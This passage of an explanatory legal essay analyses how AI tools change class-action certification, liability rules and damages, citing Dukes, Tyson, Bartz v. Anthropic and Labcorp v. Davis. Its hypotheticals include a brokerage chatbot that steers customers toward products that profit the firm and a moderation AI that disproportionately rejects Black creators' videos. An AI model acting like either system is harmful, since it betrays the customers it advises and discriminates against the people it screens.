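The two algorithms complicate a single patient's lawsuit because experts must argue about both. In a class action, the experts can have that argument once for all the patients. If the court accepts that Algorithm Z is a fair comparison, the parties can run everyone's data through it without hiring an expert to assess each patient.

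Suppose medical records eventually show that Algorithm A missed 400 cancers, and Algorithm Z detects 300 of them from the original data. The other 100 patients have no claim, because a sound tool would have missed their cancers too. The medical records are essential because, when two programs disagree about a patient, we can't tell from the disagreement alone which one is right.

The rerun also can't show what the delay did to the 300 patients who remain. One may have needed much harsher treatment, while another's cancer may have been just as treatable when a doctor found it a month later. So the rerun replaces 400 disputes about diagnosis with one dispute about Algorithm Z, but it could leave 300 disputes about injury. Wilf-Townsend acknowledges that some individual assessment may remain. In a case like this one, that assessment could be enough to defeat predominance.

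Wilf-Townsend expects the same technique to be useful elsewhere. A neutral program might identify which customers got self-serving advice from a brokerage's automated adviser, or which medical payments an unlawful pricing tool reduced.

### The objection to "Trial by Formula"

Courts may not accept this kind of proof. In *Dukes*, the plan was to try a random sample of the women's claims and give every other class member the average award, discounted by the share of sample claims that had failed. As Salib explains, an earlier court had done something similar in *Hilao v. Estate of Marcos*, a case about torture, executions and disappearances. A jury found for 135 of 137 sample claimants, and the judge used those results to calculate a lump sum for everyone else.

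The Supreme Court rejected the plan in *Dukes* and called it "Trial by Formula". It held that Wal-Mart had a right to an individual decision about each woman's back pay, and that a procedural rule like Rule 23 could not take that right away.

Five years later, in *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo* (2016), the Court accepted an average as evidence. The workers wanted pay for the time they spent putting on and taking off protective gear. Tyson had not kept the records the law required, so the workers relied on a study of how long this took on average. The Court allowed the study because a worker suing alone could have used it too.

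Wilf-Townsend thinks a patient suing alone could probably use Algorithm Z, which makes his example more like *Tyson* than *Dukes*. Algorithm Z also uses each patient's own data, whereas the *Dukes* plan would have given everyone outside the sample the same discounted average. But machine learning is still a form of statistical reasoning, and he doesn't predict that judges will stop being wary of it.

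Algorithm Z could also fail for a reason similar to the one in *Comcast v. Behrend* (2013). The Court rejected a model of customers' losses because it assumed four kinds of anticompetitive conduct, three of which were no longer in the case. If the plaintiffs chose a state-of-the-art program that does better than the standard of care requires, it would count patients whose cancers an adequate tool would also have missed.

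### Letting an algorithm finish the jury's work

Salib would give algorithms a larger role. A jury would decide a representative sample of the class members' claims. A program trained on the verdicts and the evidence behind them to imitate the jury would then decide the other members' individual questions. In a milder version, either side could challenge any of the program's answers.

Wilf-Townsend argues that this would survive *Dukes* because the Court's underlying concern was accuracy for each individual. He says courts can't decide whether to accept a new method just by asking whether existing law allows the same proof in an individual case, since judges created the accepted statistical methods. He also points out that juries don't explain their answers, though the program couldn't explain its answers either.

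The proposal is still harder to reconcile with *Tyson* than Algorithmic Diagnosis is. A jury can hear evidence about Algorithm Z and reject it. Salib's program replaces the jury for everyone outside the sample, and a person suing alone could not ordinarily win by showing that a program predicts a jury would agree with them.

*Personalized Class Actions*, a response published in the *Texas Law Review*, separates two kinds of accuracy. A method has defendant accuracy if the company pays the right total, and plaintiff accuracy if each person receives the right amount. For example, suppose 3,000 of 10,000 class members have valid claims worth $10,000 each, and an algorithm correctly judges 90 percent of the valid claims and 90 percent of the invalid ones.

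| Method | People with valid claims | People with invalid claims | Company pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect decisions | $10,000 each | Nothing | $30 million |
| Sample average | $3,000 each | $3,000 each | $30 million |
| Algorithm | 2,700 get $10,000; 300 get nothing | 700 get $10,000; 6,300 get nothing | $34 million |
| No class, and nobody sues alone | Nothing | Nothing | $0 |

The sample average gives the right total but gets every individual award wrong. The algorithm gets most awards right but overcharges the company by $4 million, because it wrongly accepts more claims than it wrongly rejects. More accurate individual awards therefore don't guarantee the right total. The court could correct this by using the jury's sample to estimate the total and then reducing each award to about $8,800.

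Wilf-Townsend finds it "mystifying" that the Supreme Court cares so much about plaintiff accuracy when most plaintiffs would otherwise recover nothing. He accepts the requirement but asks whether Salib needs the sample trials. In a pay case, a formula could estimate what the employer pays men with the same education, experience and performance scores as each woman, and the court could award her the difference. Some women would receive nothing and others a large amount.

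This works best for discrimination claims, where individual plaintiffs already rely on statistical comparisons. For a product that may cause cancer, the court would need an explicit formula for weighing each person's exposure, the warnings they received and other possible causes. The response concedes that courts are not used to writing such formulas.

The paper is less convincing when it suggests that better statistics would probably have satisfied the Court in *Dukes*. The majority wrote that even a pay gap in every Wal-Mart store would not have given the women a common question, because they hadn't identified a specific practice behind it. A promotion algorithm would have been such a practice. More detailed comparisons can also hide discrimination. If biased managers gave women lower performance scores, comparing them only with men who had the same low scores would hide some of the bias.

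### Which effect wins

Wilf-Townsend thinks much depends on whether companies adopt AI to reduce variation or increase it. Their purpose helps predict whether class actions will become easier or harder to bring overall, but a judge deciding whether to certify a particular class has to ask how alike the claims are now. A chatbot may be more consistent than the staff it replaced but still too inconsistent for a class action.

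Whether claims are alike depends mostly on what the law requires the plaintiffs to prove. Everyone affected by a program shares its design, but differences accumulate before the final outcome as employers choose their settings and recruiters or landlords decide whether to follow the recommendation. Most of those differences are irrelevant if the design itself is unlawful, but all of them may matter if each person must prove that the design changed their outcome. In the latter case, certification depends on whether the differences can be resolved cheaply from records or by rerunning the program.

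The brokerage could face either kind of claim over the same chatbot. If the law forbids it to use a chatbot that favors its own products, 50,000 customers would have to prove nearly all the same facts. If the law compensates only customers who would otherwise have bought something better, each of them must show what a fair chatbot would have recommended. There may be no way to find that out when the answer changes from one run to the next.

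## Liability rules that make group claims possible

Legislators can make claims more alike by changing what plaintiffs have to prove. Wilf-Townsend discusses two ways to do this. A law can make a tool's developers liable as well as its users, or it can penalize the use of a forbidden tool without requiring proof of what the tool changed. He also thinks class actions could support new kinds of liability for harms that nobody could prove alone.

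### Holding developers liable

Upstream liability falls on those who build or train an AI tool instead of those who use it, so plaintiffs can rely on the tool's design, which is common to all their claims. As enacted in 2024, Colorado's AI law required developers of certain systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination that existing law already prohibited. Only the state's attorney general could enforce it, so private plaintiffs couldn't base a class action on it. The Federal Trade Commission has sought comment on a similar rule for companies that have reason to know people will use their products to impersonate businesses or officials. Plaintiffs can also ask judges to interpret existing law as imposing upstream liability, as Derek Mobley did by suing Workday instead of the employers that rejected him. But changing the defendant doesn't help much if plaintiffs must still prove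 what happened to each of them, which is why Workday emphasizes that its customers use different settings.

Wilf-Townsend's main example is copyright. Authors and publishers accuse AI companies of copying their works to train models, and of infringing again when the models reproduce those works for users. A claim about training depends largely on whether a work was in the training data. A court has to ask this about every work, but the answer may be easy to find if the company kept a searchable copy of the data or used a public collection such as Common Crawl.

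Claims about outputs vary much more, because models memorize some works and not others. Cindy Chang, in a note for a New York University law journal, gives the example of a famous speech that a model learns word for word because it appears on so many websites. A court may also have to compare each output with the original and ask whether the user deliberately got around the company's safeguards.

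### *Bartz v. Anthropic*

In *Bartz*, the judge certified a class over conduct even earlier than training. Anthropic had downloaded up to seven million copies of books from three pirate libraries in 2021 and 2022. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that fair use, a defense to infringement, covered the training but not a permanent library of pirated copies, according to Publishers Weekly's *Judge Rules Class Action Suit Against Anthropic Can Proceed* (2025). The class he certified in July covers downloaded books whether or not Anthropic trained on them, according to MLex's *US judge certifies 'pirated books' class of copyright owners suing Anthropic* (2025).

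The case therefore supports Wilf-Townsend's general point about upstream conduct but doesn't show that a court would certify a class over training. It also shows that common questions carry a risk, because a single ruling can defeat every class member's claim. Alsup's fair use ruling would have done this if he had certified a class over training first.

Anthropic objected that identifying the books and their owners would be a nightmare. Alsup pointed out in the *Order on Class Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) that Anthropic had already identified books for its own purposes. For instance, it needed to find duplicates, because a model trained on several copies of a book memorizes the text and performs worse. It used ISBNs, the standard numbers for published books, and hashing, which turns each file into a short code that can be compared with others.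 The plaintiffs proposed to trace each ISBN to a copyright registration, and from there to an owner. According to the law firm Benesch, Alsup refused to certify a class for Books3, the smallest of the libraries, because its files were less complete and had less identifying data.

Ownership was a harder problem, and Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025) criticizes the decision for glossing over it. One plaintiff, Charles Graeber, had given a publisher the exclusive right to reproduce *The Good Nurse* in English, sold film options, and licensed translations through his own company. Alsup simplified matters by limiting the class to the right to make copies. He included those who held that right and authors who had transferred it in return for royalties. Under the later settlement, co-owners divide the money by contract or by a default split, and a special master resolves their disputes.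 Individual questions remained, but they affected who got the money more than whether Anthropic was liable.

The $1.5 billion settlement won final approval in July 2026. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) applies it to 482,460 works, at about $3,000 each before fees and costs. By April, owners had claimed 91.3 percent of the works, and only 350 had validly opted out. Class members gave up their claims over Anthropic's past copying but kept any claims over its models' outputs, which Wilf-Townsend expects to be hard to bring as a class. The parties settled while Anthropic was asking an appeals court to review the class certification, so no higher court ruled on Alsup's decision.

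### Why most authors could not have joined

A copyright owner can seek either actual or statutory damages. Actual damages depend on what the infringement cost the owner or earned the infringer, while statutory damages in *Bartz* could range from $200 to $150,000 a work. Chang argues that most AI copyright classes seeking actual damages can't satisfy predominance, because each member would have to show that the company used their work, how it affected the model, and what harm followed.

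Statutory damages avoid most of this, but they are available only for works the owner registered in time, generally before the infringement began. At the standard fee of $65, a poet would pay $13,000 to register 200 poems separately. Chang concludes that statutory damages will mostly help publishers and established authors, and that lawyers will have to leave everyone else out of their classes.

Chang wrote that no judge had yet decided whether to certify an AI copyright class. Alsup has since certified one in *Bartz*, and he limited it to registered works, which fits Chang's argument well. Anthropic had based its estimate of possible damages on about five million distinct works, roughly ten times as many as the settlement covered. The case is also some evidence against Chang's claim that AI training is too opaque for a court to tell whose work a company took, because Anthropic's catalogs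 made that possible for two of the three libraries.

Chang recommends that judges use issue classes more often. In an issue class, the court decides one common question for everyone and leaves the rest for later. A judge could decide whether a company's training method infringes copyright, for example, without deciding what each artist lost. This would help an artist with a large claim. But someone who lost $200 would still have to prove that loss alone, and would probably give up even after winning the common question. Helping that person would require changing what the law makes them prove.

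### Penalizing the use of a forbidden tool

Per se liability makes group claims possible because it makes using a certain tool on someone unlawful, whatever the result. If the AI-scored interview in *Baker v. CVS* counts as a lie detector test, which Massachusetts forbids employers to require, CVS owes damages to everyone who had to take it, including people it hired. The court does not have to determine who would have got a job without the interview.

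Suits under Illinois's biometric privacy act, such as those against Domino's Pizza and Meta, work similarly, because liability depends on whether the company collected the data unlawfully, not on how it then treated the customer. Wilf-Townsend suggests that lawmakers could take the same approach to AI that targets people with political misinformation, or to fake intimate images, so that victims of those images wouldn't have to prove damage to their reputations.

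These laws make predominance easier to satisfy, but plaintiffs in federal court may still lack standing, because *TransUnion v. Ramirez* requires a concrete injury. In that case, a credit bureau had wrongly flagged thousands of people in its files. The Supreme Court held that people whose reports the bureau had never sent to anyone could not recover damages. Chang describes how a federal judge in New York relied on that decision to dismiss a suit by the news publisher Raw Story against OpenAI, because Raw Story hadn't shown that the alleged violation of copyright law actually harmed it.

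Standing depends on the right a statute creates. In *Baker*, the judge held that CVS's failure to give a required notice about lie detectors was enough of an injury, but suggested that the missing notice might not be enough for applicants who never took such a test. A legislature that wants people to be able to sue in federal court therefore has reason to specify what they lose when a forbidden tool is used on them, such as information or privacy, instead of only penalizing its use.

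### Classes that include uninjured people

*TransUnion* left open whether a court can certify a class before it has excluded the uninjured members. The Supreme Court agreed to decide a version of that question in *Labcorp v. Davis*. Blind patients had sued Labcorp, a laboratory company, over touchscreen check-in kiosks that they couldn't use. California law provides at least $4,000 for each violation, and the potential damages came to about $500 million a year. Labcorp objected that the class included patients who would have gone to the front desk anyway.

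Garrett, Marcus and Wilf-Townsend's *Amicus Brief of Legal Historians and Scholars of Representative Litigation* (2025), which supports the patients, argues that courts have for centuries settled common questions first and worked out who should recover afterwards. In the eighteenth century, for example, when a few sailors from a privateer, a private ship licensed to capture enemy vessels, sued for prize money, an English court would determine the whole crew's share. An official called a master then invited the other sailors to prove their claims. Those who stayed away could not later dispute the total.

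In June 2025, the US Supreme Court dismissed *Laboratory Corporation of America Holdings v. Davis* without deciding whether damages classes may include uninjured people. Howe explains in *Justices dismiss dispute over class-certification standards* that the trial judge had approved two different class definitions, and that by the oral argument it was fairly clear that the case didn't present the question. Justice Brett Kavanaugh dissented. He would have barred such classes, reasoning that uninjured members don't share the others' injury and that including them raises the stakes until companies settle. Lower courts continue to disagree on the question.

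The history is a good answer to the claim that a court must identify every injured person before it certifies a class. But this answer works only if those people can be identified eventually. A sailor could prove that he had served on the ship, while some people harmed by AI may never be able to prove anything similar.

### When nobody can tell who was harmed

Wilf-Townsend calls these harms probabilistic wrongs. In his example Biased Content Moderation, a video platform uses AI to screen uploads, and evidence shows that the AI rejects Black creators' videos about 20 percent more often than similar videos by others. He adapted the example from *Newman v. Google*. The judge in that case found it plausible that YouTube's algorithm could discriminate by race, but dismissed the suit because the plaintiffs, after six chances, had not adequately alleged that it had discriminated against them.

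Rerunning the videos through a fairer program may not settle who was harmed, because several programs can be equally fair overall and still give different results for individual videos, a problem known as model multiplicity. Suppose the biased tool rejected 1,200 of 10,000 videos by Black creators, and a fair tool would have rejected 1,000. Two fair programs, X and Y, each reject 1,000 of those 1,200, but only 800 of the videos they reject are the same. Program X would identify 200 victims, and Program Y would identify 200 completely different ones. In the cancer screening example, medical records eventually showed who had been ill, but there may be no comparable fact about which videos deserved rejection.

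In Self-Dealing Chatbot, a brokerage must act in its customers' interests, but its chatbot favors products that earn the firm more. Even this single program is inconsistent, since it might recommend the expensive product to a customer on one run and a better one to the same customer on the next. Wilf-Townsend supposes that a fair chatbot would have recommended the high-profit products to 4,000 customers, and that this one recommended them to 5,000. It therefore steered 1,000 customers wrongly, but nobody knows which of the 5,000 they were.

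If each of those 1,000 people lost $1,000, the firm caused $1 million of harm. What it pays depends on the liability rule:

| Rule | Each of the 5,000 receives | Firm pays |
|---|---|---|
| Individual proof | Nothing | $0 |
| Per se liability, with a full award for everyone | $1,000 | $5 million |
| Proportionate damages | $200 | $1 million |

A plaintiff must usually show that the defendant more likely than not caused the loss. Individual proof fails here because each customer has only a one-in-five chance of having been wrongly steered. The same standard can make a firm pay too much. If the chatbot had steered an extra 5,000 people instead of 1,000, each customer's chance would be 5,000 in 9,000, or about 56 percent. If a court accepted those statistics as proof, all 9,000 could recover in full, and the firm would pay $9 million for $5 million of harm.

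Under proportionate damages, the court estimates the total harm and divides it among everyone who might have suffered it. If a fair tool would have affected *b* people, the faulty one affected *e* more, and each wrongly affected person lost *L*, then each person receives

*L* × *e* / (*b* + *e*)

and the firm pays *L* × *e*, exactly the harm it caused. The result is only as good as the estimate of *b*. If the firm's experts persuaded the court that a fair chatbot would have recommended the products to 4,500 people, the bill would fall by half.

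The idea comes from mass torts, the large injury cases over products such as toxic chemicals. Scientists may be able to show that a chemical caused 20 percent of the cancers in a population but not which ones. The law professor Alexandra Lahav calls this "chancy causation". David Rosenberg proposed in 1984 that courts award damages in proportion to the probability that the defendant caused each person's illness.

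### Paying people who lost nothing

Wilf-Townsend admits that proportionate damages compensate people badly. In his example, $800,000 of the $1 million goes to customers who would have bought the same product anyway, while the victims recover a fifth of their losses. He defends the approach mainly as a deterrent, because the firm pays for the harm it caused rather than paying nothing or five times that amount.

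This partly addresses Kavanaugh's worry that uninjured members inflate a company's liability, because here they only reduce everyone else's share. The American Antitrust Institute similarly noted in its *Labcorp* brief that uninjured members usually don't change the damages claimed in antitrust cases, but can in some statutory damages cases.

*TransUnion* is a more serious obstacle, because it applies even if the total is right. A legislature could try to avoid the problem by defining the wrong as giving disloyal advice, which all 5,000 customers received. Federal judges would still have to decide whether receiving disloyal advice is a concrete injury in itself, but state courts could hear such claims under their own rules. Wilf-Townsend also mentions, in a footnote, paying the money to someone other than the victims, such as a related charity. That preserves the deterrent but doesn't compensate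 the victims.

Courts have so far been reluctant to adopt proportionate damages on their own. They also cannot use Rule 23 to do it, because the Rules Enabling Act, which lets the Supreme Court write procedural rules, forbids rules that change substantive rights. A class action therefore cannot entitle a customer to $200 if that customer would recover nothing suing alone. Wilf-Townsend sees more promise in new AI legislation, which could make proportionate damages part of the underlying law. Each customer would then have a $200 claim of their own, and the class action would only combine those claims. The audits that many AI bills call for could supply the evidence of bias across the group.

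### When only the group has a claim

Statistics would not help the members of the Minor Authors' Guild in Wilf-Townsend's last example. Each has written one unsuccessful book, and a company trained a language model on all the books. Wilf-Townsend assumes, contrary to Alsup's ruling in *Bartz*, that the training was unlawful. The members sue for unjust enrichment, which would require the company to hand over its profit from the wrong.

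The company proves that the model would have worked just as well without any one author's book. The authors prove that without all of their books it would have been too poor to sell. Writing *V* for the company's profit:

*V*(all books) − *V*(all but one author's book) = 0

*V*(all books) − *V*(all but the class's books) = *V*(all books)

If the court considers the authors one at a time, it will find no profit to award, however many of them sue, even though together they are responsible for all of the profit. Wilf-Townsend calls this an aggregate wrong and thinks the same can happen with privacy, since one person's data may be worthless while a million people's data let a company draw valuable inferences.

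Class action law has no general doctrine that lets a group win when none of its members has a valid claim. Even in suits for a court order under Rule 23(b)(2), where judges can treat the group more as a unit, the named plaintiffs need their own valid claims. Wilf-Townsend thinks courts might still find for the authors without new legislation, because unjust enrichment comes from equity, which gives judges more flexibility over remedies. He expects judges to use that flexibility only when the whole group is before them. For other kinds of claim, legislatures would probably have to act. Legislatures could also let one person sue on behalf of the public, as some statutes already do, but he thinks class actions are the natural model because they include protections for absent people.

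Judges who accepted the authors' theory would also have to decide how to divide the profit. Newspapers, bloggers and programmers might each be able to show that the model would have failed without their work. If the company made $10 million and five such groups each claimed all of it, the claims would come to $50 million. The problem doesn't arise in the example because it includes only one group, but a real training set would contain work from many.

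Statutory damages avoid the problem by setting a fixed amount for each work. In *Bartz*, an obscure book brought the same $3,000 as a bestseller, and nobody had to show what either had contributed to the model. A legislature could set similar payments for unregistered works or personal data, but it would have to choose the amount carefully, because even small payments add up to an enormous total when a company has used data from everyone.
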